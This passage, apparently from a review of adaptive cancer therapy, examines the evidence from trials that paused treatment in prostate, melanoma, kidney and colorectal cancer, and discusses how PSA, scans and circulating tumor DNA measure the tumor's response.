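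These simulations are not independent evidence that competition prolonged control, because the researchers built in the assumption that sensitive cells restrain resistant ones. They also used the same competition coefficient for every man. If the adaptive group did better partly because its men were healthier, fitting the model to their results could have overestimated the strength of competition. Nobody counted resistant cells in these patients, so the four long-term responders might have had slow-growing tumors with few resistant cells at the start.

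In the researchers' model, pausing treatment after PSA had fallen by 20 percent gave longer control than waiting for a 50 percent fall, and waiting for 80 percent gave shorter control. They had chosen 50 percent as a compromise because pausing after a smaller fall would require more frequent tests and visits.

### Savings on abiraterone

Mason and colleagues used billing records to compare 15 men on adaptive therapy with 21 on continuous abiraterone. Average annual costs per patient were $79,093 on adaptive therapy and $146,782 on continuous treatment. Abiraterone accounted for about $59,000 of the $67,689 difference. Other care also cost less on average with adaptive therapy, but that difference could have been due to chance.

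The estimate uses the brand-name price of abiraterone, $108 for 250 milligrams before a 13 percent discount. Mason and colleagues found generic versions listed at $14 to $97. At the lowest generic price, the saving on the drug would shrink in proportion, to about $7,700 a year. This saving does not depend on whether adaptive therapy delays resistance, because patients use less of the drug either way. But if adaptive therapy controlled the cancer for a shorter time, patients could need the next treatment, and incur its cost, sooner.

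### The trial in castration-sensitive cancer

The Moffitt group's next trial tested adaptive therapy at an earlier stage of the disease. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) reported on 16 men with metastatic castration-sensitive cancer. Before enrolling, the men took a testosterone-lowering drug for 12 to 16 weeks, with abiraterone, enzalutamide or apalutamide for 8 to 12 of those weeks. Men whose PSA had fallen by more than 75 percent could enroll, and they then stopped both drugs.

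The researchers measured PSA and testosterone every six weeks. Treatment restarted when PSA or scans showed progression, and the choice of drugs depended on testosterone:

- Above 100 nanograms per deciliter, the man restarted only the testosterone-lowering drug.
- Between 50 and 100, he restarted only the second drug, and added the first if his PSA had not halved after six weeks.
- Below 50, he restarted both.

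The men stopped again once their PSA had fallen by at least half.

The trial's main aim was to test whether adaptive abiraterone treatment was feasible. The researchers judged it a success because none of the 16 men had progressed on scans after 12 months. However, a man counted as evaluable only after 12 months of treatment under the protocol, so anyone who dropped out earlier would not have been among the 16. At least one man withdrew because he refused to restart the testosterone-lowering drug.

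After a median follow-up of 26 months, four men had PSA progression during treatment, and two of them had also progressed on scans, both at 28 months. Eight men had spent less than 40 percent of the time on treatment. Side effects improved or disappeared when testosterone recovered during the breaks.

The Moffitt trial had no comparison group, and its results are not clearly better than continuous treatment would give. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports that the median time without radiographic progression was 33 months in LATITUDE, a trial of continuous abiraterone in castration-sensitive disease. LATITUDE enrolled high-risk patients, while only 5 of the 16 men at Moffitt met its definition of high risk. Few of the 16 would have been expected to progress within 26 months on either schedule.

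The trial also fits poorly with the idea that breaks work by preserving many sensitive cells. The researchers kept the first course of treatment short to preserve these cells, but the drug combination was so effective that PSA fell by more than 90 percent in every man, to a median of 0.09, far below the level of 4 that they had criticized in SWOG 9346. Many sensitive cells may still have survived, since PSA exaggerates the loss of cells when testosterone is low. But the two men who seemed to benefit most, each going more than a year without treatment, were those whose tumors had disappeared from the scans, and strong competition between cells is unlikely in a tumor too small to see.

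### ANZadapt

ANZadapt, a phase II trial in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, is the first randomized comparison of AT50 with continuous treatment. *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer*, a page from the Anticancer Fund, the Belgian charity that funds the trial, describes a plan to enroll 168 men with castration-resistant cancer and few or no symptoms. Each man and his doctor choose either abiraterone or enzalutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor. Half of the men take the drug continuously, and the other half follow the AT50 rule, with monthly PSA tests during the breaks.

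Randomization makes it much less likely that one group starts out healthier. The researchers also assign men separately by their choice of drug and by whether the cancer has spread to organs such as the liver or lungs, to balance both factors between the groups.

Unlike the men in the Moffitt pilot, participants in ANZadapt join before they have taken abiraterone. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists earlier treatment with abiraterone or enzalutamide as a reason for exclusion. Some men assigned to adaptive therapy will never have a 50 percent fall in PSA and will stay on the drug. Including them makes the comparison fair, but any benefit will look smaller than it would among responders alone.

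The primary endpoint is the time to treatment failure. Onderzoek met Mensen's *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone* (2022), the trial's entry in a Dutch register, specifies failure "while on treatment". ANZUP, the cancer trials group that runs the Australian and New Zealand part, told the trial's hospitals in a newsletter (2024) that PSA progression counts only after a man has taken the drug without interruption for at least eight weeks. If scans show progression during a break while PSA is still below its original level, he restarts treatment, and his PSA at that point becomes his new baseline.

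ANZadapt therefore shares a weakness with the Moffitt pilot. A rise in PSA or a worse scan can count as treatment failure in the continuous group but only lead to a restart of treatment in the adaptive group. If adaptive therapy does better on the primary endpoint, the drug will have kept working for longer, but the men won't necessarily have lived longer or spent more time without growing tumors. The trial will also measure survival, time until pain worsens, progression on scans and quality of life.

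ANZadapt is too small to show whether adaptive therapy extends survival unless the effect is large. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 40 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.41, the ratio in the pilot. To have the same chance of detecting a ratio of 0.75, which would still matter a great deal to patients, it needs about 380 deaths, more than twice the number of men in ANZadapt.

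The men and their doctors know who is taking breaks, and some of the researchers expect the breaks to extend survival. In the newsletter, the study chair, Craig Gedye, welcomed the chance to "finally be proving the survival benefit of evolutionary therapy". Such expectations could influence decisions about when treatment has failed, though regular scans and agreed criteria reduce this risk. The investigators told the Onderzoek met Mensen register that adaptive dosing could shorten the time to progression, which they considered very unlikely.

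Recruitment was slow at first. By June 2024, the Australian hospitals had enrolled 29 men, and the researchers had lowered the minimum PSA for entry from 10 to 2 because the higher minimum kept out too many patients. In 2026, ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page listed the trial as "In Follow-up", with a target of 84 men in Australia and New Zealand. No results appear to have been published as of October 2026.

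All participants also give blood samples at the start and every 12 weeks for analysis of ctDNA, the tumor DNA that circulates in the blood. Researchers could use these samples to test the explanation as well as the treatment. If sensitive cells hold resistant ones back, the total amount of DNA from resistant cells, and not just its share of the ctDNA, should grow more slowly in the men who take breaks from treatment.

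## Treatment breaks in melanoma, kidney and colorectal cancer

Researchers have also run randomized trials of treatment breaks in cancers that have no marker as convenient as PSA. In melanoma, patients who took breaks tended to progress sooner. In kidney and colorectal cancer, breaks seemed to do little harm and may have helped, but those trials had different aims. The melanoma trials were based on mouse experiments in which a break harmed the resistant cells directly, whether or not sensitive cells were competing with them.

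### Drug dependence in resistant melanoma

At least half of melanomas have a mutation that keeps the enzyme BRAF switched on. BRAF activates a second enzyme, MEK, which activates a third, ERK, and active ERK makes the cell divide. The drug vemurafenib blocks mutant BRAF, so ERK activity falls and the tumor usually shrinks, but most patients relapse.

In *Modelling vemurafenib resistance in melanoma reveals a strategy to forestall drug resistance* (2013), Das Thakur, Salangsang and colleagues implanted a patient's melanoma in mice and gave the mice vemurafenib for eight weeks. Resistant tumors appeared in 2 of 10 mice. The researchers implanted pieces of one of these tumors in new mice. They found no new mutations in BRAF, MEK1 or the related RAS genes. Instead, the resistant tumors made much more mutant BRAF than the original tumor, so enough of the growth signal got through despite the drug.

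A hypothetical example shows how this can make a cell dependent on the drug. Suppose melanoma cells divide only when their ERK activity is between 30 and 300 units, and the drug blocks 80 percent of that activity. An original cell has an activity of 100 without the drug and 20 with it, so the drug stops it from dividing. A resistant cell with four times as much BRAF has an activity of 400 without the drug, which is too high, and 80 with it, so it divides only when the drug is present.

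The cells in the experiment behaved much like this. Cells from the resistant tumor were hard to grow in a dish unless the medium contained some vemurafenib. They multiplied fastest at 50 nanomolar and more slowly at higher or lower concentrations. At 50 nanomolar, their ERK activity was about the same as that of the original cells without the drug. When the researchers raised BRAF activity in the original cells, ERK activity rose and the cells grew more slowly.

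In mice, resistant tumors began to shrink within 10 days of the last dose, while their ERK activity rose. They later grew back, and by then their ERK activity had returned to its earlier level. A resistant tumor from a second patient also shrank at first in all four mice taken off treatment. Resistant cells therefore had a negative growth rate for a while without the drug, which means the fitness penalty of resistance was above 100 percent.

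Das Thakur and colleagues then treated mice carrying the original, sensitive tumor. Seven mice got vemurafenib continuously, and nine got it for four weeks at a time with two-week breaks. The mice on continuous treatment developed lethal resistant tumors within 100 days, but none on the intermittent schedule did so in 200 days. The researchers got a similar result with a tumor from another patient, setting the breaks separately for each mouse. Sensitive cells grew during the breaks but still responded when treatment resumed. The comparison mice stayed on the drug throughout, unlike those in the paclitaxel experiments described earlier, so a difference in the length of treatment can't explain the result.

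There was less evidence of drug dependence in patients. *ERKed by too much signaling*, a 2026 review, traces this evidence to reports of melanoma patients who responded to a BRAF inhibitor again after a break. The first report, from 2012, described only two patients, and both had received the immunotherapy drug ipilimumab during the break. *Overcoming resistance to BRAF inhibition in BRAF-mutated metastatic melanoma* describes contrary evidence from a series of 114 patients. Those who kept taking a BRAF inhibitor after their cancer progressed lived longer than those who stopped, although doctors may have kept healthier patients on the drug.

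### Two trials of fixed breaks

*Continuous versus intermittent BRAF and MEK inhibition in patients with BRAF-mutated melanoma* (Algazi, Othus and colleagues, 2020) reported the larger test of this idea, a phase II trial called S1320 at 68 sites in the United States. All patients first took the BRAF inhibitor dabrafenib and the MEK inhibitor trametinib for eight weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 206 patients whose cancer had not progressed to continue both drugs or to stop them for three weeks in every eight.

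*Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma* (Gonzalez-Cao, Mayo de las Casas and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial in Spain with vemurafenib and the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib. The investigators randomized 70 patients at the start of treatment, and the breaks began after 12 weeks.

| | S1320 | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Both drugs, 3 weeks in every 8 | Vemurafenib 2 weeks and cobimetinib 3 weeks in every 6 |
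| Median progression-free survival, continuous | 9.0 months | 16.2 months |
| Median progression-free survival, intermittent | 5.5 months | 6.9 months |
| P value | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| Overall survival | Median 29.2 months in both groups | No significant difference |

Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. In S1320, the count starts after the eight-week lead-in, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Spanish ones.

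Algazi and colleagues call their difference statistically significant because they had decided in advance to accept a p value below 0.2. Phase II trials can use such a lenient threshold because they help researchers decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile. Neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05, but both trials favored continuous treatment. Combining the results by a standard method gives a p value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

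Some of the gap in S1320 may come from how the researchers detected progression. They scheduled scans for weeks when patients in both groups were taking the drugs, and the protocol required a second scan to confirm any growth seen at other times. But 12 of the 101 patients in the intermittent group left the study without that second scan after an unscheduled one showed growth during a break. Some of these tumors might have shrunk again once the patients resumed the drugs.

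The equal overall survival fits this possibility, since earlier progression would matter less if the drugs could still control some of the tumors that grew during breaks. Patients in the intermittent group lived somewhat longer after progression, but this could be due to chance (P = 0.20). About half of each group went on to other treatments, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference in survival.

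### Why the breaks did not help

Trametinib leaves the body slowly, with a half-life of about four days. Algazi and colleagues suggest that its level may have fallen too gradually to give resistant cells the sudden rise in ERK activity that harmed them in mice. Gonzalez-Cao and colleagues reject this explanation because breaks also failed with the drugs they used, vemurafenib and cobimetinib, which have half-lives of about three and two days. Their argument is strongest for cobimetinib, because only about 9 percent of it would remain one week into a break, compared with 20 percent of the vemurafenib and 30 percent of the trametinib.

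The breaks could also have failed because their timing was fixed. A three-week break may come while one patient's tumor is still shrinking and another's is about to grow. Das Thakur and colleagues used a fixed schedule successfully, but all the mice on it had tumors from the same patient. Inna Smalley and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in mice with melanoma, adjusting the schedule to each tumor's response controlled the disease better than either continuous treatment or fixed breaks. If timing explains the failure in patients, that failure is not evidence against adaptive therapy, which was designed to avoid fixed schedules. Wu and colleagues list two trials that use tumor DNA in the blood to guide adaptive therapy in melanoma.

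The lead-in treatment might have killed too many sensitive cells before the first break, as the Moffitt group argued about prostate cancer. This could explain why breaks did not help, but not why patients who took them progressed sooner. If nearly all the remaining cells had been resistant, stopping the drugs would have done little harm. The earlier progression suggests that the drugs were still holding back many of the cells.

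If resistant cells depend on the drug, the breaks may have come too early. Algazi and colleagues suggest that these dependent cells may need more than eight weeks to become common. If dependent cells fell by half during a three-week break and the other cells grew by 1 percent per day, a tumor with 10 percent dependent cells would grow by 16 percent, while one with 80 percent would shrink by 35 percent. The first tumor would look larger on a scan even though the break had removed some of its resistant cells.

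Drug dependence may also be uncommon in patients, or present in only some of their tumors. Gonzalez-Cao and colleagues analyzed tumor DNA from the blood of eight patients whose cancer had progressed. They found extra copies of BRAF, which might make cells dependent, but also changes in other genes, including NRAS, KRAS and PIK3CA. Das Thakur and colleagues had claimed only that some kinds of resistance put cells at a disadvantage without the drug. If a patient's metastases are resistant in different ways, a break might shrink one and let another grow, and that growth alone can count as progression.

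Adaptive therapy can work even if resistant cells have no fitness disadvantage, so a lack of drug dependence would not refute it. It would only remove an unusually large disadvantage that would have made melanoma a favorable cancer for treatment breaks.

If sensitive cells compete only weakly with resistant ones, treatment breaks let the tumor grow for little gain, which would be a direct objection to adaptive therapy. The trial results are compatible with weak competition, but neither team measured how fast resistant cells grew with and without breaks. Competition might have slowed the resistant cells a little, but not enough to make up for the regrowth of sensitive cells.

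Results from subgroups of patients are inconclusive. Competition should matter most in patients with a lot of cancer, who usually have detectable tumor DNA in their blood. In the Spanish trial, breaks did worst in these patients, whose median progression-free survival was 6.2 months with breaks and 13.3 months without. In S1320, the limited data suggested the opposite, with breaks doing worse in patients who had no detectable tumor DNA.

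Some melanoma cells survive treatment in a slowly dividing, drug-tolerant state. According to Algazi and colleagues, these cells gain fitness when the drugs stop, unlike the drug-dependent cells. *Adaptive Therapy for Metastatic Melanoma* (Kim, Brown and colleagues, 2021) also describes switching between sensitive and resistant states as a route to resistance. Such cells could undermine adaptive therapy unless they quickly become sensitive again during breaks. If they do, a break could restore the drug's effect even without competition from sensitive cells.

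### Breaks until progression in kidney cancer

In kidney cancer, researchers were more interested in sparing patients side effects. In *The STAR trial*, Collinson, Brown and colleagues (2011) aimed to find out whether a better quality of life during breaks could offset any loss of survival. The drugs were sunitinib and pazopanib, which mainly block the growth of blood vessels that feed the tumor, so the distinction between sensitive and resistant cancer cells fits this treatment less well.

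Brown, Royle and Gregory (2023) reported on 920 patients at 60 hospitals in the United Kingdom in *Temporary treatment cessation versus continuation of first-line tyrosine kinase inhibitor*. Everyone was to take a tyrosine kinase inhibitor for 24 weeks. Patients whose cancer was then under control either continued the drug or stopped until the cancer progressed. Those who stopped then took the drug again for at least 24 weeks and could have another break if it worked. Their breaks lasted a median of 87 days. Patients who continued on sunitinib also had two weeks off in every six, which is the standard schedule.

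Median survival was 27 months with breaks and 28 without. The trial tested whether breaks were non-inferior on both survival and quality-adjusted life-years, which count each year of life according to how well the patient feels. Breaks met the standard for quality-adjusted life-years. On survival, they met it in the analysis of all randomized patients with kidney cancer but narrowly missed it in the analysis of only those who had followed the protocol. The plan required both analyses to succeed, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. Brown and colleagues nevertheless saw no clinically meaningful loss of life expectancy.

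Only 488 of the 920 patients were still in the trial after week 24. Most of the others had stopped treatment because of progression or side effects before they could take a planned break. Including them in the comparison makes the two groups look more alike, because both groups were supposed to get the same treatment until week 24. The comparison is a fair test of offering breaks to everyone who starts treatment, but it is less informative about patients who take one.

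Breaks did not clearly reduce severe side effects over the whole trial. Severe fatigue affected 15 percent of patients who were assigned to breaks and took them, compared with 8 percent of those on continuous treatment. After week 24, the median number of treatment cycles was six in both groups, so the typical patient with breaks took as much drug as the others, but over a longer time.

An earlier phase II study used a rule closer to AT50. According to Brown and colleagues, patients stopped sunitinib after four cycles if their tumors had shrunk by at least 10 percent, restarted when the tumors grew by more than 10 percent, and stopped again after another 10 percent reduction. The investigators concluded that these breaks were feasible and did not make treatment less effective. The rule restarts treatment after less regrowth than AT50 does and uses scans instead of a blood marker.

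### IMPROVE in colorectal cancer

IMPROVE, an Italian phase II trial, had an aim closer to that of adaptive therapy. In *Intermittent or Continuous Panitumumab Plus Fluorouracil, Leucovorin, and Irinotecan*, Avallone, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) asked whether breaks could prevent or delay resistance, as well as make treatment safer and easier to follow. They treated patients with metastatic colorectal cancer with chemotherapy and panitumumab, an antibody that blocks the growth-signal receptor EGFR. One group received the drugs continuously, while the other stopped after eight cycles and restarted when the cancer progressed.

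The trial randomly assigned 137 patients to intermittent or continuous panitumumab plus FOLFIRI. Median progression-free survival was 17.5 months with breaks and 11.2 months with continuous treatment, according to MedPath, which also reports fewer serious skin reactions in the group that took breaks. The ASCO Post's *Intermittent or Continuous Panitumumab Plus FOLFIRI in First-Line Treatment* describes the trial as noncomparative, meaning that it was not designed to establish which schedule was better. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that breaks can extend survival, which is a stronger conclusion than its design supports.

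The outcome measure also favored breaks. Alfonso De Stefano, one of the investigators, told HMP Global Learning Network that they reported progression-free survival *on treatment*. As in the Moffitt prostate trial, tumor growth during a break therefore did not have to count as failure. Suppose the drugs work for a total of 12 months of use, whatever the schedule. Taken continuously, they fail at month 12. If a patient takes them for four months, stops for five and takes them for another eight, they fail at month 17, even if sensitive cells never held back resistant ones.

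De Stefano and colleagues found no harm to overall survival in updated results. If this holds up, patients could spend months off the drugs and lose little. IMPROVE-2, a phase III trial in patients whose cancer began on the left side of the colon or in the rectum, is now testing this more directly. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Intermittent or Continuous Panitumumab Plus FOLFIRI* gives the trial's hypothesis as non-inferior time to treatment failure with intermittent treatment. A positive result would support treatment breaks, but it could occur even if breaks did not delay resistance.

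## Measuring tumor burden and clonal composition

Adaptive therapy is a feedback loop, so a wrong or late measurement of the tumor leads to a wrong dose. Doctors need to know how much cancer the patient has in total (the tumor burden) and how much of it is resistant. Most tests that guide adaptive dosing today measure only the tumor burden.

### Blood markers, scans and tumor DNA

Men can have a PSA test weekly or monthly, but PSA tracks tumor size only loosely. Browning and colleagues point out that healthy prostate tissue also produces PSA and that a urinary tract infection can raise it. In one version of their model, PSA peaked later than the tumor did, so a doctor relying on PSA would act slightly late.

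In ovarian cancer, doctors use the blood marker CA125 in a similar way. The disease often spreads diffusely through the abdomen without forming tumors that a scan can measure reliably, according to *Lack of relationship between TIMP-1 tumour cell immunoreactivity, treatment efficacy and prognosis*. Like PSA, CA125 gives one number for the whole body, so a single growing metastasis can go unnoticed.

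Scans can show metastases. *Enabling Evolutionary Therapy in Metastatic Cancer Lacking Serum Biomarkers* (2025) explains that they are also the main way to follow cancers without a reliable blood marker, such as metastatic non-small cell lung cancer. Doctors usually judge scans using a set of rules called RECIST, tracking a few tumors and measuring each in one dimension.

These rules fit adaptive dosing badly. A spherical tumor that shrinks to half its volume loses only 21 percent of its diameter. Regrowing to its original volume then increases its diameter by 26 percent, and RECIST counts a 20 percent increase from the smallest value as progression. An ordinary AT50 cycle could therefore count as treatment failure unless the trial makes an exception for treatment breaks. Scans are also infrequent, and in the Moffitt abiraterone trial they were 12 weeks apart.

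A biopsy can identify resistant cells, but it is invasive, so doctors cannot repeat it often. Wu and colleagues see circulating tumor DNA (ctDNA) as the most promising alternative because a blood sample can show both tumor burden and which clones are present.

Some tumors release too little DNA into the blood to be tracked this way. Researchers found circulating tumor DNA (ctDNA) before treatment in 93 percent of the melanoma patients they tested from one trial and 89 percent from another, which left no signal to follow in the rest, according to Healio's *Circulating tumor DNA could help guide treatment of BRAF V600-mutant metastatic melanoma* (2021). To measure resistance, the laboratory must also know which DNA changes to look for, and a test for one mutation misses clones that resist the drug in another way.

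### A steady total with a growing resistant share

In the earlier example of a tumor held at half its carrying capacity, 1 percent of the cells are resistant at the start, and their number grows by 1.35 percent per day. Suppose the patient's PSA is 40 and every cell produces the same amount of PSA. Suppose his blood sample also contains 400 copies of tumor DNA, and a test can identify which copies came from resistant cells.

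| Day | PSA | Resistant share of the tumor | Resistant DNA copies in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1% | 4 |
| 100 | 40 | 4% | 15 |
| 200 | 40 | 15% | 60 |
| 300 | 40 | 57% | 230 |
| 341 | 40 | 100% | 400 |

The rising dose gives some warning before containment fails on day 341, but PSA gives none. The dose rises because the drug has to kill a growing share of the remaining sensitive cells to hold the total number of tumor cells steady. If the kill rate is proportional to the dose, the dose has risen by only about 16 percent on day 200 but has doubled by day 290. Under AT50, the doctor would notice at about the same point that the drug can no longer halve the PSA.

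The DNA test could detect the change months earlier, but only if the sample contains enough tumor DNA. A sample with 28 copies instead of 400 would contain an average of 0.3 copies from resistant cells on day 0 and about 1 on day 100, so the chance of finding none on day 100 is about one in three.

### Noisy PSA in simulated patients

Browning and colleagues studied how errors in PSA affect adaptive therapy, using the records of Bruchovsky's trial of intermittent androgen deprivation. Of the 109 men, 85 had enough PSA readings both on and off treatment. They tried to fit a two-population model to each of these men's records separately and succeeded for 73. The model included cell turnover and assumed that resistance reduces a cell's fitness in the absence of treatment.

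For each man, they collected many sets of parameter values that could plausibly have produced his PSA curve, instead of a single best set. They treated each PSA reading as the size of the tumor plus an error that can persist. With the values fitted to Patient 99, PSA could stay about 20 percent too low for several months while the tumor did not change. More frequent tests would not fix this, because readings taken close together share much of the same error.

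Using only the best set of values can also give false confidence. For another man, Patient 36, the best set predicted that he would not relapse, but 35 percent of the plausible sets predicted that he would. Across all 73 men, the figure was 43 percent.

The researchers then simulated AT50 with a PSA reading every 30 days. The tumors often strayed outside the intended range of 50 to 100 percent of their starting size because the readings were inaccurate and infrequent. Even so, the errors were about as likely to lengthen Patient 99's time to progression as to shorten it. AT50 delayed progression longer than continuous treatment did in about 95 percent of all simulated cases that progressed. It also gave the largest average gain of the adaptive schedules they tried.

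Xie and colleagues found that PSA errors cut the time to progression under AT50 almost in half. Different definitions of progression may explain why Browning and colleagues got a different result. Xie and colleagues counted growth during a treatment break, while Browning and colleagues counted only growth during treatment.

The 95 percent figure applies to few of the simulated cases. Only about 12 percent progressed within 100,000 days, or 274 years. In most of the others, the tumor never grew more than 20 percent above its starting size, even with continuous treatment. These men would have no progression to delay, and treatment breaks would leave them with a larger tumor.

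### The risk of metastasis

To weigh this harm, Browning and colleagues used the metastasis risk described earlier, which rises with tumor size, and set it at 1 percent per day for a tumor at its carrying capacity. Under this assumption, continuous treatment did better than AT50 whether or not the simulated patients eventually progressed. For Patient 99, AT50 almost always delayed progression, but it delayed metastasis in only about 27 percent of the simulations.

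If the two schedules carried the same risk, each would do better in about half of the simulations. If each schedule's risk were constant over time, 27 percent would mean that the risk under AT50 was about 2.7 times the risk under continuous treatment. The paper states at one point that Patient 99's expected time to metastasis was shorter under continuous treatment, but this is probably a slip, since it conflicts with the 27 percent figure and the paper's conclusion.

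The result depends on the assumed risk of metastasis, which nobody has measured. Browning and colleagues expect adaptive therapy could do better if metastasis is rare, because most of the danger would then come after the tumor escapes control. In men whose cancer has already spread, such as those in the abiraterone trial, a first metastasis is no longer the relevant outcome, though new metastases can still harm them.

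### Predicting one schedule from another

Modelers often fit a model to patients on one schedule and use it to predict how they would do on another. Browning and colleagues worked out when this is possible, even if the model is correct:

| Data from | Schedules the data can predict |
|---|---|
| No treatment | No treatment |
| Continuous treatment | Continuous treatment |
| Adaptive therapy | Adaptive therapy, no treatment |
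| Intermittent therapy, if resistant cells were sometimes rare and sometimes common | All four |

Records of continuous treatment are unsuitable because they include no treatment breaks. Records of adaptive therapy include breaks, but if the therapy works, resistant cells stay so rare that their growth barely affects total tumor burden. The information about their growth rate falls with the square of their share of the tumor, so a tenfold smaller share gives a hundredfold less information. It is therefore hardest to predict what continuous treatment would have done for the patients in whom adaptive therapy works best.

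Using the wrong model makes predictions even less reliable. The researchers simulated a tumor in which the drug halved the division rate of resistant cells, then fitted a model that assumed the drug had no effect on them. The fitted model reproduced the AT50 data well but gave unreliable predictions for continuous treatment and for fixed cycles of 100 days on and 100 days off.

In such a tumor, the error favors adaptive therapy whichever treatment the data come from. Suppose a patient on adaptive therapy takes the drug half of the time. His resistant cells divide on average at 75 percent of their full rate, compared with 50 percent on continuous treatment. A model fitted to his data overestimates how fast resistant cells would divide under continuous treatment, so continuous treatment looks worse than it is. A model fitted to a patient on continuous treatment underestimates how fast they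 would divide during adaptive therapy, so adaptive therapy looks better than it is. This second error could affect the Moffitt group's claim that every man in its comparison group would have done better on adaptive therapy.

Browning and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the 12 men whose records did not fit the model may exaggerate both the reliability of the predictions and the benefit of adaptive therapy.

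### Trials guided by CA125 and ctDNA

ACTOv is a randomized phase II trial of adaptive carboplatin in women whose ovarian cancer has returned but still responds to platinum drugs. In the adaptive group, the dose depends on changes in CA125. Valcz and colleagues give its enrollment target as 80 patients. Browning and colleagues described the trial as under way in August 2026, and no results appear to have been published.

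Hockings and colleagues expect adaptive therapy to work best when the dose is adjusted to changes in the resistant population, which CA125 cannot measure. Their DNA method might eventually guide dosing, but it needs more than two samples for a reliable estimate, and a doctor may have to adjust the next dose before a third is available.

Two melanoma trials use ctDNA to decide when to pause and restart treatment. The older one, NCT03543969, began at Moffitt in 2018 and enrolled 14 patients. It tests encorafenib and binimetinib, which block BRAF and MEK, along with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. Moffitt Cancer Center's *Adaptive BRAF-MEK Inhibitor Therapy for Advanced BRAF Mutant Melanoma*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists it as no longer recruiting and due to finish in December 2026.

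The newer trial, NCT06470880 or DyNAMIc, is a randomized British study of encorafenib and binimetinib. Its protocol, the Christie NHS Foundation Trust's *Circulating tumour DNA guided Adaptive BRAF and MEK Inhibitor therapy (DyNAMIc)* (2026), sets a target of 40 patients. Patients in the adaptive group take the drugs for four weeks and then stop. This first course is half as long as that in S1320, the larger trial of fixed breaks in melanoma, so more of the drug-sensitive cells may survive it.

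All patients give blood every two weeks, and the laboratory counts copies of mutant BRAF per milliliter of plasma. If the count rises past a set threshold during a break, the patient restarts treatment from a reserve pack of tablets at home. The researchers will check whether the laboratory can report results within five working days. A board that includes doctors, a statistician and a mathematician can change the thresholds as the data come in. It also reviews patients whose scans show progression without a rise in ctDNA.

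Patients need at least 7 copies of circulating tumor DNA per milliliter to join, down from 15 in an earlier version of the rules. Some patients will still have too little to take part.

In a melanoma with a BRAF mutation, both sensitive and resistant cells usually carry the mutation, so the BRAF count mainly measures total burden, as PSA does. Resistant cells with extra copies of the gene would each add more to the count than other cells. The researchers plan to study the clones separately, but the dosing rule does not depend on the proportion of resistant cells.

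The trial's main outcome is whether the BRAF count falls when patients restart the drugs after their first break. A fall would show that the tumor still responds, but it would not show that the break delayed resistance. The trial also compares progression-free survival, but in the adaptive group it generally counts only progression during treatment, which favors that group. ISRCTN's *Assessing if stopping and starting standard of care medication* (2023), the trial's registry entry, still listed it as recruiting in June 2026, with an expected end date of September 2027.

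### CHRONOS and the return to an earlier drug

ctDNA has already guided treatment in colorectal cancer. Tumors that become resistant to antibodies against the receptor EGFR often carry mutations in RAS, BRAF or EGFR itself. After patients stop the antibody, these mutations can become rarer in the blood. In *Circulating tumor DNA to guide rechallenge with panitumumab in metastatic colorectal cancer* (Sartore-Bianchi, Pietrantonio and colleagues, 2022), the researchers reported on CHRONOS, a phase II trial that used a blood test to decide who could return to such a drug.

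*The Role of Monoclonal Antibody Targeted Therapy (Panitumumab)* describes a study in which researchers screened 52 patients who had responded to an anti-EGFR antibody in the past and had since progressed on another treatment. Sixteen still had resistance mutations in their blood and could not join. The researchers gave panitumumab alone to 27 patients without detectable mutations. Tumors shrank substantially in 8 of them (30 percent), and the disease was under control for a time in 63 percent.

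The review *Circulating Tumor DNA* reports that the time since the last anti-EGFR treatment did not predict who would respond. Some patients responded after less than a year. This is a reason to decide by measurement rather than by a fixed interval. But CHRONOS did not treat the patients with mutations, so it cannot show how much the test improved the choice. *Liquid biopsies to monitor and direct cancer treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in two earlier retrospective studies of patients who had returned to these drugs, those with RAS mutations in their blood did worse.

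Resistant cells could remain after a negative test. *Unveiling acquired resistance to anti-EGFR therapies in colorectal cancer* reports that responses lasted a median of only 17 weeks and that nearly half of the patients later had at least two resistance mechanisms at once. The trial supports using ctDNA to choose when to return to a drug, but it did not test containment. Where resistance mutations had disappeared, the treatment in between might have killed the cells that carried them, without any competition from sensitive cells.

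### Delays and errors in lung cancer

In the 2026 preprint *Assessing the Operational Feasibility of Evolutionary Therapy*, Soboleva, Honasoge and colleagues asked whether adaptive dosing could work in metastatic non-small cell lung cancer. They created virtual patients from a clinical trial's data and simulated long intervals between tests, measurement errors and late appointments.

Holding the tumor at a larger size delayed progression longer when information was perfect, but with errors and delays it could make treatment fail early, because the tumor had less room to grow before it passed the limit. For example, a tumor that grows by 1 percent per day off treatment and is scanned every eight weeks can be just under the threshold for restarting the drug at one scan and 75 percent above it at the next.

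Given these problems, a rule with one threshold worked better than a rule with two, such as AT50. Adjusting each patient's schedule over time helped some patients but required thorough follow-up.

### When to abandon containment

Wu and colleagues advise doctors to reconsider adaptive therapy if resistant cells expand despite the changes in dose, or if there is no sign that sensitive cells are suppressing them. Expansion alone is not enough reason to reconsider it. In the worked example, resistant cells double every 51 days even though containment is succeeding, compared with every 26 days without suppression. A doctor therefore needs to know how fast the amount of resistant DNA is growing, not just whether it has appeared or what share of the total it makes up.

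Over four weeks, resistant DNA would grow 1.5-fold with suppression and 2.1-fold without it, a difference that random variation could easily hide in a sample with a few dozen resistant copies. Over eight weeks, it would grow 2.1-fold and 4.5-fold, a difference that is much easier to detect. The table shows how much time the doctor would have left after eight weeks of tests and a one-week wait for the last result, if the sensitive cells were not suppressing the resistant ones at all.

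| Resistant cells when first detected, share of starting tumor size | Days until they reach the starting size | Days left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 171 | 108 |
| 3% | 130 | 67 |
| 10% | 85 | 22 |
| 30% | 45 | None |

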